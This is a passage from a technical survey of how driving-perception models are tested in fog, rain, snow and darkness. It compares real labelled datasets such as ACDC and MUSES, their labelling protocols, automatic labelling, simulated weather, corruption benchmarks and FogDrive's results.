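| IDD-AW | camera, near-infrared | pixels | 5,000 images | 1,500 | 1,000 (low light) | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| MUSES | camera, event camera, lidar, radar | pixels | 2,500 images | 583 | 1,000 | 584 | 583 |
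| Seeing Through Fog | cameras, lidar, radar, infrared | 2D and 3D boxes | 12,000 road samples | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CADC | 8 cameras, lidar | 3D boxes | 7,000 frames | – | – | – | 7,000 |
| WADS | lidar, cameras | class of each lidar point | 1,828 scans | – | yes | yes | yes |
| RADIATE | radar, stereo camera, lidar | boxes on radar images | about 43,000 images | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gohari and colleagues | 5 cameras | boxes | 750 images | 120 | 120 (no light) | 120 | 120 |

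The entries marked "yes" come from *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021), a survey that lists the conditions in 32 driving datasets. The survey also lists Boreas, which combines camera, lidar and radar data and covers rain, snow and night but not fog.

### Weather shares in general driving datasets

Detectors are usually trained on general driving datasets, most of which were not designed to cover bad weather. In *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021) sorted frames from several of these datasets by condition. Of the 38,054 frames they used from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, 25,105 (66 percent) fall under "day", 8,966 (24 percent) under rain and 3,983 (10 percent) under night. In A\*3D, another dataset with camera and lidar,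 26 percent of 37,665 frames were recorded at night. They found no fog or snow in nuScenes, A\*3D, KITTI or Waymo Open.

Mirza and colleagues' frame counts for Waymo Open do not show each condition's share of the dataset. Their training sets for day and night contain exactly 15,000 frames each, which suggests that they set a limit. Rain has only 994 frames for training and 199 for validation. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) puts the whole dataset at 230,000 frames. If Mirza and colleagues used every rainy frame, rain makes up about half a percent of Waymo Open.

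BDD100K has by far the most night images, with about 40,000 in its detection part. Its segmentation part has 10,000 images, of which 7.7 percent show snow, 3.5 percent night, 2.1 percent rain and 0.2 percent fog. These percentages don't apply to the detection part, where the share of night images is more than ten times as high.

Among these datasets, night has the most camera images labelled with boxes. BDD100K, A\*3D, nuScenes and the Waymo Open frames that Mirza and colleagues used contain roughly 70,000 night frames in total. For rain, nuScenes and Waymo Open have about 10,000 frames, and BDD100K adds more. For snow, CADC has 7,000 frames. Most of the fog images come from ACDC, which has 1,000, and from Seeing Through Fog, where fog makes up part of the 12,000 road samples. Many of the frames for every condition come from continuous video, so the differences between these totals are more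 informative than the totals themselves.

### Why fog can look both plentiful and scarce

Zhang and colleagues concluded in their survey that driving datasets cover rain adequately but fog and snow less well. Their table lists 32 datasets, of which 24 include rain, 23 night, 18 snow and only 11 fog. They explain that fog seldom lasts long enough for a team to catch it on a recording drive. Researchers also tend to record their local weather, so the rain in nuScenes comes from Singapore and the snow in CADC from Ontario. They add that the quality of snow data varies widely between datasets, because falling snow and snow on the ground are different problems.

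The verdict is right about fog, but a table of ticks is weak evidence for it, because a tick shows only that a condition occurs in a dataset, not how often. Mapillary Vistas, with about 10 foggy images in 25,000, gets the same tick as ACDC, which has 1,000 foggy images. Another of the 11 ticks belongs to Foggy Cityscapes, where all the fog is synthetic, so there was even less real fog than the ticks imply. The tick for rain in Waymo Open is almost as poorly supported. Surveys also disagree on the ticks. Zhang and colleagues and *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) credit A\*3D with rain, but Mirza and colleagues list it as having none.

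*All You Need for Object Detection* reports the same imbalance four years later, with night and rain covered in several widely used benchmarks and fog or snow documented in fewer datasets. ACDC, IDD-AW and MUSES contain enough fog images to bring the number of pixel-labelled images level with rain, but most datasets still have no fog at all. A team can now test a segmentation model in fog with about as much material as in rain, but it has less material for checking whether the result holds across many cities and cameras.

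Labelled fog images are plentiful only if generated images are counted. Foggy Cityscapes has 20,550 scenes, and *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2019) adds the 25,000 scenes of Foggy Synscapes, which are rendered entirely by computer. FogDrive has 132,996 frames from a driving simulator, each in three densities of fog. That makes almost 400,000 foggy images, more than a hundred for every real foggy image with pixel labels. This ratio somewhat overstates FogDrive's value, because its frames come from 666 scenes of 20 seconds each and have boxes only for four-wheeled vehicles, so it cannot test whether a detector finds pedestrians in fog.

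Fog's lead over the other conditions is doubtful even among generated images, because simulators can also produce rain and darkness. CARLA, the simulator used to make FogDrive, has settings for rain, fog and time of day, though Zhang and colleagues list none for snow. The clear advantage of generated fog is that its visibility is known, which is not true of any real fog dataset in Panwar and colleagues' comparison. A tester can get scores at visibilities of 50, 100 and 165 metres from FogDrive but not from ACDC.

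Dhananjaya and colleagues tagged 60,000 images by weather, several times as many as the pixel-labelled images in ACDC, IDD-AW and MUSES combined, but weather tags alone are not enough to test detectors. Some public datasets have the labels needed for testing but lack weather labels. Weikert, Steup and Mostaghim (2024) added weather labels to adverse-weather recordings from widely used datasets so that others could test lidar detection and segmentation on them. Such tagging identifies bad weather in recordings that were already labelled for other purposes, but it cannot help with fog or snow in nuScenes or Waymo Open, which contain neither.

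## The case for recording and labelling real weather

Many dataset builders want to fill the remaining gaps with new recordings of real weather, labelled by people. A program that computes fog or rain adds only the effects its developers thought of, so a test on its images can reveal only the failures that those effects cause. Gohari and colleagues similarly argue that computed weather cannot fully reproduce the physical noise and sensor artefacts of real recordings. Even Christos Sakaridis, who led the work on Foggy Cityscapes, later co-authored three real datasets: Dark Zurich for night, then ACDC and MUSES for all four conditions.

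One result from ACDC illustrates the advocates' argument. HRNet, a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, scored an mIoU of 80.4 on that dataset, while the older DeepLabv2 scored 65.1. On ACDC's adverse images, HRNet scored 35.3 and DeepLabv2 scored 38.0. A developer who relied on the clear-weather scores would have picked the model that did worse in bad weather, and further testing on Cityscapes would not have revealed the problem.

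### ACDC's recording and labelling protocol

ACDC was recorded in Switzerland, which is close to the mostly German setting of Cityscapes, so a model trained on Cityscapes can be tested in new weather without also being tested in a very different place. Each recording covers one condition, and a second drive along each route in clear weather provides a matching image from roughly the same spot for every adverse one.

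A program uses GPS to match positions on the bad-weather drive with positions on the clear one. It computes the distance between every possible pair, then chooses the set of matches with the smallest total distance. The matches may never run backwards along the clear route. This rule helps where a route passes the same junction twice, because the nearest GPS reading might come from the wrong pass, when the camera faced another way.

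The labelling has two stages. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020), in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, had developed the idea for the 201 labelled night images of Dark Zurich. In ACDC it works like this:

1. The annotator sees the adverse image and labels only what she can identify in it. The regions she cannot read go into a mask, a second image that marks each pixel as clear or uncertain.
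2. She then looks at the clear partner and at the video from the adverse drive, and labels as much of the uncertain area as she can. She has 20 minutes for this and starts with road users and with distant or unclear objects.
3. Whatever she still cannot identify stays unlabelled, and testers leave it out of the score.

The first stage labelled 85 percent of ACDC's pixels and the second another 7.5 percent, leaving 7.5 percent unlabelled. The share of pixels in regions that an annotator cannot read from the image alone can be much larger at night. In Dark Zurich, it is about a quarter of the labelled pixels.

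A conventional protocol would leave these hard-to-see regions out, which would make the test easier. Brödermann and colleagues measured the effect with MUSES, a dataset whose annotators worked in two stages. In the second stage, they could also consult lidar data and an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness, and they labelled about one and a half times as many objects as in the first. The researchers scored one model against both sets of labels using panoptic quality, a measure that also checks whether the model separates individual objects such as neighbouring cars. The model scored 58.0 against the first-stage labels and 46.9 against the fuller ones. The model and images were the same, so the 11-point drop comes entirely from including things that are hard to see.

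The clear-weather partner image is seriously limited because the traffic has changed by the second drive. It can show where the kerb runs under the snow, but not whether a pedestrian was standing beside it in the dark. ACDC's annotators had to rely on neighbouring video frames to label people and cars, so the labels are probably least complete for the objects that matter most.

### Scoring a model on what nobody can read

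The mask also lets a tester ask whether a model recognises that it cannot see. Sakaridis and colleagues devised a score for this, the uncertainty-aware IoU, in which a model may declare a pixel unreadable:

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

True invalids (TI) are pixels that both the model and the mask mark as unreadable, and false invalids (FI) are pixels that the model marks as unreadable although a person could read them. Suppose a sidewalk covers 100 pixels at night, 40 of them in deep shadow. A model labels 50 of the readable pixels correctly and labels the rest of the sidewalk as road. Its score for "sidewalk" is 50 / 100 = 0.50. If it marks the 40 shadowed pixels as unreadable instead, its score rises to (50 + 40) / 100 = 0.90. Marking the other 10 pixels as unreadable too would not change the score, because a false invalid lowers it as much as a wrong label does.

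Models seem to be poor at identifying which pixels are unreadable. DeepLabv3+, trained on all of ACDC, scored 70.0 when every pixel was treated as readable. When the researchers used the model's own confidence to decide which pixels to mark as unreadable, and averaged over many thresholds, the score fell to 67.8. With the human mask in place of that confidence, it would have reached 73.3. Ordinary labels cannot reveal this kind of failure, which matters because a car could slow down if it detected that it could not see.

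### What labelled images added in 2021

ACDC also tested whether models could adapt to bad weather without labelled images of it. It applied eight domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled adverse images, to the Cityscapes-trained DeepLabv2, and compared them with the same kind of model trained on labelled ACDC images. The last column gives the labelling time at ACDC's average of 3.3 hours per image.

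| Training | mIoU on ACDC | Labelling time for adverse images |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes only | 38.0 | none |
| Best of eight adaptation methods | 45.7 | none |
| 100 labelled ACDC images | 47.1 | 330 hours |
| 200 labelled ACDC images | 49.3 | 660 hours |
| All 1,600 labelled training images | 55.3 | 5,280 hours |

Most of the eight methods failed to improve on the unadapted model. In separate tests on snow, six of the seven methods scored below it. All eight had earlier made large gains on a popular benchmark that adapts models from computer-generated streets to Cityscapes, but their ranking on that benchmark was a poor guide to their ranking on ACDC. Researchers needed labelled data from real weather to discover these problems.

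The table supports labelling training images less clearly. The best adaptation method, which gives labelled clear images the overall colour and brightness of the adverse ones, came within 1.4 points of the model trained on 100 labelled images and saved some 330 hours of work. The large gain came from the full training set. The clear partner images were useful even without labels. A method that uses them raised another model, RefineNet, from 43.7 to 48.7, though training on the labels raised it to 65.3.

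These results are from 2021, and newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In 2024 Brödermann and colleagues trained a large version of Mask2Former, a newer segmentation model, on Cityscapes alone, and it scored 65.7 on ACDC. The same model trained on ACDC scored 76.3. Training on bad weather also doesn't have to reduce accuracy in good weather. HRNet trained on Cityscapes and ACDC together scored 81.2 on Cityscapes, slightly better than with Cityscapes alone, and 74.8 on ACDC.

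Labels for each condition also show which objects a model loses. ACDC's makers trained a separate DeepLabv3+ for each condition and scored it on that condition:

| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk | 77.4 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Traffic sign | 71.7 | 54.4 | 75.9 | 74.5 |
| Person | 53.5 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 78.2 |

Snow makes road and sidewalk look alike, darkness hides unlit signs, and fog reduces the contrast of people who are already small in the image. Fog and snow differ in difficulty for the pedestrian class, even though the mean scores over all 19 classes were similar, at 68.7 in fog and 70.5 in snow.

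### Real weather from somewhere else

Recording bad weather in one country does not remove the need to record it in others. Shaik and colleagues trained the same model on several datasets and scored it on IDD-AW, their images of bad weather in India. Training on Cityscapes gave an mIoU of 46 and training on ACDC gave 48, so real fog, night, rain and snow from Switzerland added only 2 points. Training on clear-weather images from India gave 54, and training on IDD-AW itself gave 64. In snow, the ACDC model did worse than the Cityscapes model, at 38 against 43.

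Part of the difference probably comes from the labels, since IDD-AW distinguishes 30 classes and ACDC only 19. But training on Indian traffic without bad weather prepared models better than training on bad weather recorded elsewhere, which weakens the claim that bad weather is what the training data lack. Even within Switzerland, the Mask2Former trained on ACDC scored 66.9 on MUSES, about 10 points below the one trained on MUSES. Filling the gap would require recording in each region where the cars will drive, and perhaps for each new camera.

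### Waiting for weather

A recording team also cannot choose the weather. Panwar and colleagues object that real weather "cannot be dialled in", which makes it hard to compare sensors at the same severity or to repeat a test. To learn how a detector's score changes when fog cuts visibility from 100 to 50 metres, a team would have to record both fog densities on the same street with similar traffic. Brödermann and colleagues recorded from November to July and then also needed a clear day for each route.

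Roads are also emptier in fog, as the few pedestrians in Foggy Zurich show. Shaik and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing frames with many kinds of road user. More than 300 of their images contain over 20 road users, compared with around 10 such images in ACDC. Testers therefore have more people and vehicles to score, but the selected frames do not represent ordinary traffic in fog.

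ACDC and IDD-AW both keep each recording to one condition. This makes a failure easy to attribute, but it leaves out combined conditions, even though fog often comes with rain and both occur at night. MUSES therefore includes night images in fog, rain and snow, which spreads its 2,500 labelled images over more combinations.

Labelling ACDC's adverse images took about 13,000 hours at 3.3 hours each, more than six years of full-time work for one person. MUSES took nearly 12,000 hours for fewer images, or over four and a half hours per image, split equally between two stages. IDD-AW's annotators needed only 1.5 to 2.5 hours per image for labelling and a quality check. That is close to the time the first stage alone took in MUSES, so the second stage accounts for much of the labelling time.

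Extra sensors cannot replace human annotators. Brödermann and colleagues found that 22 percent of the labelled objects in their foggy images returned no laser pulses, and 43 percent returned fewer than ten. They labelled camera images rather than lidar scans because a person could still see distant cars that the lidar had missed.

### Errors in labels and tags

This work produces labels that are good but not exact. When Sakaridis and colleagues had two people label the same 20 images from Dark Zurich, the two agreed on 93.5 percent of the labelled pixels. Agreement measured as mIoU would probably be lower, because mIoU gives small classes the same weight as large ones and people disagree most along edges. A difference of about one point between two models at night may therefore reflect the annotators' habits as much as the models.

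Without such a protocol, labelling errors can ruin a test. When Sakaridis and colleagues inspected the 345 night images with pixel labels in BDD100K, they found severe errors in about 70 percent. Often a dark sky was labelled as a building, which would have penalised a model for correctly recognising the sky. They kept only 87 images for their own tests.

Labels for clear-weather images can contain errors too. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports 459 errors in the Cityscapes labels and provides a revised version. Since generated fog inherits its labels from the clear image, Foggy Cityscapes may contain some of the same mistakes. Label errors are therefore a reason to label more carefully, more than a reason to avoid recording real weather.

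Weather tags can also be wrong or too coarse. Introvigne, Ramazzina and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Environment Condition Classification for Autonomous Vehicles*, re-examined the 12,997 road frames of the Seeing Through Fog dataset. The original tags allowed only one kind of weather at a time, so a frame with both fog and rain was tagged as one or the other. They also allowed only one road condition, even where the carriageway was clear and the sidewalk still snowy. A program trained to recognise the conditions from images reached 80 percent accuracy with the original tags, 90 percent after the researchers retagged the frames under the same scheme, and 92 percent with a finer scheme. Most of the improvement came from correcting tags rather than adding categories. In a weather test, results from a wrongly tagged frame are counted under the wrong condition.

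Annotators also find it hard to judge from a picture how heavily it is raining or snowing. Introvigne and colleagues used lidar, in which raindrops and snowflakes appear as isolated points, while points on a car or a wall have others close by. Their program counts a point as clutter if it has fewer than three others within a radius that grows with distance from the sensor, and it calls the precipitation heavy if clutter exceeds 8 percent of the scan. They set the 8 percent threshold using rain of known intensity in a weather chamber, and kept it for snow after checking by eye that the results looked right. The method separates light from heavy precipitation without human guesswork, but it doesn't give a rainfall rate that another team could reproduce.

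### Letting a model do the labelling

If labelling is the main expense, a large model might do most of it. Gohari and colleagues, who call manual labelling "prohibitively labor-intensive", tested this on their own recordings. These cover 24 scenarios, with four types of route each recorded in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. A 25th scenario, the campus route in ordinary daylight, was left out of the averages.

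They first compared three detectors with the 3,169 boxes on their 750 hand-labelled images. YOLOv8 is small enough to run in a car. Co-DETR and SAM3 are much larger, and SAM3 finds whatever objects a user names in words. The researchers gave it 14 names, such as "rider" and "pedestrian", merged the results into eight classes and removed duplicate boxes. Averaged over the four routes, the scores on the strict version of mAP were:

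| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 33.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Rain | 36.9 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| Direct sunlight | 35.1 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Low light | 39.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| No light | 25.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 |
| Mean | 34.2 | 53.2 | 56.1 |

Boxes that are slightly too large or too small also lower the strict average, so a score of 56 does not mean that 44 percent of the boxes are wrong. SAM3 scores about the same on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Its lead over Co-DETR comes mostly from dark scenes. Co-DETR was slightly better in rain and snow, so the best automatic labeller may depend on the conditions.

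Training on SAM3's labels, with no hand-drawn boxes, raised YOLOv8's mean score from 34.2 to 50.2, and its score in fog on the highway by almost 29 points. The researchers held back the 750 test images, but the training frames came from the same drives, so they probably showed many of the same streets and even the same parked cars. The largest gain, nearly 33 points, came in direct sunlight on residential roads. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on the same routes and cameras, and it would take a test on new roads to separate that from better detection in bad weather.

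The study supports automatic labelling for training more than for testing. SAM3 can both outline objects and draw boxes around them, but Gohari and colleagues used and checked only the boxes, for eight classes such as cars, people and traffic lights. The classes did not include road, sidewalk or kerb, so the result does not show whether SAM3 can produce the pixel labels that take annotators hours. The check also left out objects smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, about one percent of the image's height, and distant pedestrians are often that small. On unlit highways, SAM3 scored only 26.8.

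The human boxes covered only objects that the annotators could identify, so SAM3 was not penalised for missing a car that fog had hidden from them. ACDC's second stage labels such regions, which requires a clear picture of the same place. An automatic labeller could in principle use that picture too, but someone would still have to drive the route twice.

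## The case for generating weather

The main argument for generated weather is experimental control. A program can add different densities of fog to the same street scene while every car stays in place, so any change in a detector's score comes from the fog. Tremblay and colleagues argue that measuring how 100 millimetres of rain an hour affects a detector would require a labelled dataset recorded entirely in rain of that intensity. None exists, and they consider the cost of recording one prohibitive.

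Generated weather doesn't have to look perfect to be useful for comparing detectors, because two detectors can be tested in the same rain. Whether the weather is realistic enough for the result to hold on a road is a separate question.

### Rain measured in millimetres per hour

Tremblay and colleagues built a rain generator that can simulate anything from light rain at 5 millimetres an hour to a storm at 200. They added rain to clear images from KITTI and Cityscapes and ran six detectors and six segmentation models on them. At 200 millimetres an hour, every detector lost at least 12 percent of its clear-weather score, and three lost 25 to 30 percent. Segmentation scores fell further, with drops of almost 60 percent in strong rain. One segmentation model, ESPNet, ranked among the best three in clear weather but lost 85 percent of its score in the heaviest rain and came last. The ranking of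 the models therefore depended on how hard it was raining, which a tester could not discover from images tagged only "rain".

Generated weather can be used to measure how a detector's score falls as one condition gets worse, but not to rank the conditions, because metres of visibility and millimetres of rain have no common scale. Mirza and colleagues used the same group's software to add rain and fog to KITTI. The detector YOLOv3, trained on the clear images, scored an mAP of 77.5 in clear weather, 69.0 in the generated rain and 34.2 in the generated fog. The lower score in fog doesn't show that fog is worse than rain, because the researchers chose the intensity of both, and one of their example images has fog with a visibility of only 20 metres.

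### Fog and snow in lidar data

Fog weakens a lidar's laser pulse on its way to an object, and weakens the echo again on the way back. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, therefore compute the echo from a solid object as

echo in fog = echo in clear weather · exp(−2 · α · distance)

where α is the attenuation coefficient, the counterpart of β in the camera equation. At a visibility of 100 metres, α is about 0.03, and a car 30 metres away returns exp(−1.8), or 17 percent, of its clear-weather echo. At a visibility of 50 metres it returns less than 3 percent.

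The droplets also send back an echo. If it is stronger than the weakened echo from the car, the lidar reports a point in the air, closer than the car. The program computes both echoes for every point in a clear scan. If the car's echo is stronger, the program dims the point but leaves it in place. Otherwise, it moves the point to the distance where the fog's echo peaks, with a little random variation so that the false points don't form a neat circle around the sensor. Most false points appear in directions where nothing solid stands nearby. The boxes from the clear scan remain valid.

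The settings are only as good as the fog model behind them. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculates scattering from droplet sizes, whereas the usual approximation uses only visibility. The two approaches gave comparable results in moderate fog, but the study recommends using droplet sizes for dense fog. Visibility may therefore not fully describe how fog affects lidar in the dense conditions that matter most.

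Snow consists of separate flakes, so a smooth formula doesn't describe it well. In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022), the program scatters virtual flakes around the sensor, with their number and size set by a snowfall rate of up to about 2.5 millimetres an hour. For each laser beam, it works out which flakes are in the way and what share of the beam each one blocks. The strength of an echo is then proportional to

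reflectivity · share of the beam / distance²

Suppose a snowflake 4 metres away blocks 1 percent of a lidar beam, and the rest reaches a car at 50 metres. If both reflect light equally well, the flake's echo is proportional to 0.01 / 16 = 0.00063 and the car's to 0.99 / 2,500 = 0.00040. The lidar records the flake because its echo is stronger, and the scan loses a point on the car. Beams that hit no flake keep their original reading. The program also simulates a wet road, because a thin film of water reflects much of the pulse away from the sensor and leaves holes in the scan of the road.

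### Simulators

A simulator draws the whole scene, so it knows where every object is and can label every frame without an annotator. CARLA, the open-source simulator behind FogDrive, is also the source of the largest synthetic driving dataset of its time. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *SHIFT*, used it to produce 2.5 million labelled frames in 4,850 sequences. They varied cloud, rain, fog, time of day and the density of traffic, but not snow. Models that they trained on clear daytime frames scored as follows:

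| Task | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation (mIoU) | 83.6 | 62.4 | 54.6 | 42.8 |
| Object detection (mAP) | 46.9 | 21.0 | 41.3 | 15.4 |

Fog lowered the detector's score by 55 percent, and rain lowered it by only 12 percent. Rain was worse for the segmentation model, lowering its score by 35 percent, compared with 25 percent for fog. The results again depend on the chosen intensities, but both models were tested on the same simulated fog and rain. Which weather is worse can therefore differ between models, even within one dataset.

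In 600 of the sequences, the weather or the light changes during the drive, for example from day to night and back. Sun and colleagues used these to test a segmentation model that keeps adjusting itself while in use. The model got better at night scenes as darkness fell, but did not regain its original daytime accuracy when daylight returned. Datasets recorded in one condition per drive, such as ACDC, can't reveal this problem. A team that recorded a real sunset would have to label frames throughout it.

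### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark damages an existing test set in fixed ways and at fixed strengths, so that every research group can run the same test. The idea comes from ImageNet-C, a damaged version of a standard image collection. For driving, Dong and colleagues designed 27 kinds of damage to camera and lidar data in 2023. They applied these to three public datasets to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, according to the review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024). They corrupted only the validation data, according to *RoboFusion* (2024), so a model trained in the usual way has seen none of the damage beforehand. The benchmarks are still used, for instance in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

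*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a similar benchmark for lidar alone, with eight kinds of corruption at three severities. For fog, snow and wet ground, it uses the physical methods of Hahner and colleagues. Two of its test sets are also named KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so papers that report a score on "nuScenes-C" may have used different data.

Their main measure compares a model's errors with those of a fixed baseline model:

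corruption error = sum of (1 − score) / sum of (1 − baseline score)

with each sum taken over the three severities. A model that scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 where the baseline scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 has a corruption error of 1.5 / 1.8 = 0.83, and any value below 1 is better than the baseline. Kong and colleagues tested 34 models and found that some recent segmentation models with excellent clear-weather scores were less robust than the older baseline.

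These benchmarks have less variety than their size suggests. The 90,456 labelled scans in Kong and colleagues' KITTI-C are the same 3,769 validation scans repeated 24 times. KITTI-C measures the effect of each corruption precisely, but adds no new streets or pedestrians.

The average scores on these benchmarks also mix weather with other corruptions, so assessing performance in fog or snow requires the separate results. Only three of the eight corruptions in *Robo3D* are weather effects. The others include motion blur, blocked laser beams and interference from other cars' lidars. The detector in *DepthFusion* (2025) lost an average of 6.7 points of mAP over all the corruptions in nuScenes-C, but less than 3 points in weather.

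Newer tools corrupt data from several sensors together. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) alters nuScenes camera and lidar data at several severities, and *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests detectors with heavy fog or snow in both sensors at once. This is closer to real driving, where fog affects both camera and lidar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides 94 fault-simulation routines for camera, lidar and radar at four severities. They cover weather as well as damaged lenses, miscalibration and software errors. The software records the type and severity of the fault for each frame.

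### Steering tests that need no labels

Software testers have a way around the shortage of labels. They often can't say what the correct output of a program is, but they can say how it should respond when the input changes. Checking such a rule is called metamorphic testing. *DeepTest* (2017) applied it to neural networks that steer a car from camera images. If a program adds light rain to a picture of a bend, the bend stays the same, so the steering angle should too:

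|angle with weather − angle in clear weather| ≤ tolerance

If a model steers 10 degrees to the left in a clear picture and 25 degrees to the left in the same picture with generated rain, at least one of the angles must be wrong. The tester can report an error without knowing which, so any clear driving video can be used for testing, labelled or not. Machiraju and Balasubramanian's study of fog and steering relied on the same reasoning.

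The test detects only one kind of error, inconsistency. A model that always steers straight ahead would pass every time, as would one that takes a bend too wide but equally wide in clear weather and rain. The test also doesn't work for decisions that should change with the weather, such as speed. It finds failures with little effort, but passing it is weak evidence that the car would stay on the road.

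*DeepTest* produced its fog and rain with simple image filters. *DeepRoad* (2018) instead used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. According to the review *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), *DeepRoad* argued that filters can't reproduce complex weather. However, a network that redraws the picture may change the road as well as the weather, and the steering rule holds only if the road stays the same.

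### Image translation and video models

Tremblay and colleagues surveyed 67 people to compare their physical method of generating rain with image translation by a CycleGAN, the kind of model that produced Machiraju and Balasubramanian's fog. On a realism scale from 0 to 1, participants rated the translated images 0.68 and the physically computed ones 0.44. Translation alone offered no way to set the amount of rain. Adding physically computed streaks to the translated images made this possible but lowered their rating to 0.52.

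Video models have since made generated scenes much more realistic. GAIA-1 and GAIA-2, from the British self-driving company Wayve, generate driving scenes from video, text and the car's actions, and GAIA-2 can do so for several cameras at once. According to the survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026), such videos can serve as training data for driving and as test data for rare or dangerous conditions. Some newer models, including Nvidia's Cosmos 3, also generate lidar data to match the video (*Beyond the Camera*, 2026).

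A video generated from a text prompt has no object labels, so someone has to label it like a real one. It may also contain things that don't exist on any road, and a detector that misses a distorted object has not necessarily made a mistake. *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) documents melting traffic cones, a bus with a distorted body and fog that comes and goes unrealistically.

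Changing the weather in a real, labelled video avoids the labelling, provided that the objects stay where they were. *AutoAWG* (2026) does this for fog, rain, snow and night. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, do it for fog, rain and snow with a model based on Nvidia's Cosmos. They first had to create matching pairs of clear and bad-weather videos for training:

1. An image editor and a video model turn a real bad-weather video into an approximate clear version.
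2. The main model learns to turn the clear version back into the real one, so it always learns its weather from real footage.
3. The model then learns to remove weather as well, and produces more realistic clear versions to replace the approximate ones.
4. SAM3 outlines the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians before and after a translation, and the training rewards the main model when the outlines match.

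The last step raised the average overlap of the outlines from 0.54 to 0.69. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from SAM3, but 0.69 is still low for a method that reuses labels. Ning and colleagues point out that altered lanes or vehicles would invalidate the original labels, a problem the fog equation doesn't have.

They also list imprecise control of the weather effects as a limitation of the method. The most realistic generators therefore offer weak control over severity, which was the main reason for generating weather. These generators still need recorded data. *RealWeather* was trained on 7,000 real bad-weather videos, and *AutoAWG* on a few thousand ACDC images and several hundred nuScenes videos.

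### FogDrive

Generating weather makes it possible to have the same scene in clear air and in fog. FogDrive, which Panwar and colleagues released in July 2026, has 666 scenes, each in a clear version and at the three fog densities of light (165 metres visibility), moderate (100) and dense (50). The car carries four cameras, a lidar and a radar. The camera fog comes from the standard equation and the lidar fog from Hahner and colleagues' program, with the same attenuation coefficient for both. The radar data are unchanged because radar waves, which are about 4 millimetres long, pass almost unhindered through fog droplets at least a hundred times smaller. Half of the scenes are at night, when the camera equation's assumption of a single value for atmospheric light is doubtful.

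The first experiment asked which fog a detector should train on. One detector used lidar alone and the other combined camera and lidar. Panwar and colleagues trained them on 20 percent of the light-fog scenes, on 20 percent of the dense-fog scenes, on a small mix with 8 percent of the scenes at each density, or on a large mix with 20 percent at each. The table gives the mAP, with the test fog in the column headings:

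| Training fog | Lidar: light | Lidar: moderate | Lidar: dense | Camera and lidar: light | Camera and lidar: moderate | Camera and lidar: dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light only | 91.3 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 84.3 | 76.1 |
| Dense only | 89.6 | 84.5 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 77.6 |
| Small mix | 92.8 | 87.4 | 78.3 | 89.3 | 86.5 | 75.0 |
| Large mix | 91.6 | 89.2 | 75.8 | 90.8 | 85.7 | 72.4 |

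A mix came first in five of the six columns. Panwar and colleagues conclude that mixing densities improves detection without requiring more data. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The small mix totals 24 percent, a fifth more than each single-density set. Many of the differences are only one or two points, and the researchers used the test scenes to pick the best version of each model, which favours lucky results. In dense fog, the camera-and-lidar detector did worst after training on the large mix, although that mix contained as much dense fog as the dense-only set.

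The second experiment compared removing fog from camera images before detection with training the detector, YOLOv8, on foggy images. When trained and tested on clear images, YOLOv8 scored 69.2 mAP at the 0.5 threshold.

| Method | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| The same, after dehazing with DehazeFormer | 58.5 | 50.1 | 32.7 |
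| The same, after dehazing with Dark Channel Prior | 62.7 | 55.7 | 43.8 |
| Trained on fog of the same density | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

Training on fog clearly worked best at every density. In moderate fog it even beat the clear-weather score, which Panwar and colleagues attribute to fog hiding distracting background while the labelled vehicles, all within 100 metres, remain visible. The comparison favours this remedy, though, because each detector was tested at the same fog density it trained on, and a car on the road may meet other densities.

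The dehazing results are the best argument for paired images. DehazeFormer, a neural network from 2023, was trained further on FogDrive and then restored images far closer to the clear originals than Dark Channel Prior, a 2009 method that needs no training. Yet its detection score only matched the older method's in moderate fog and was lower in light and dense fog. The dehazer that restores images most accurately is therefore not necessarily the one that helps a detector most, and measuring both effects requires a clear original for every foggy image.

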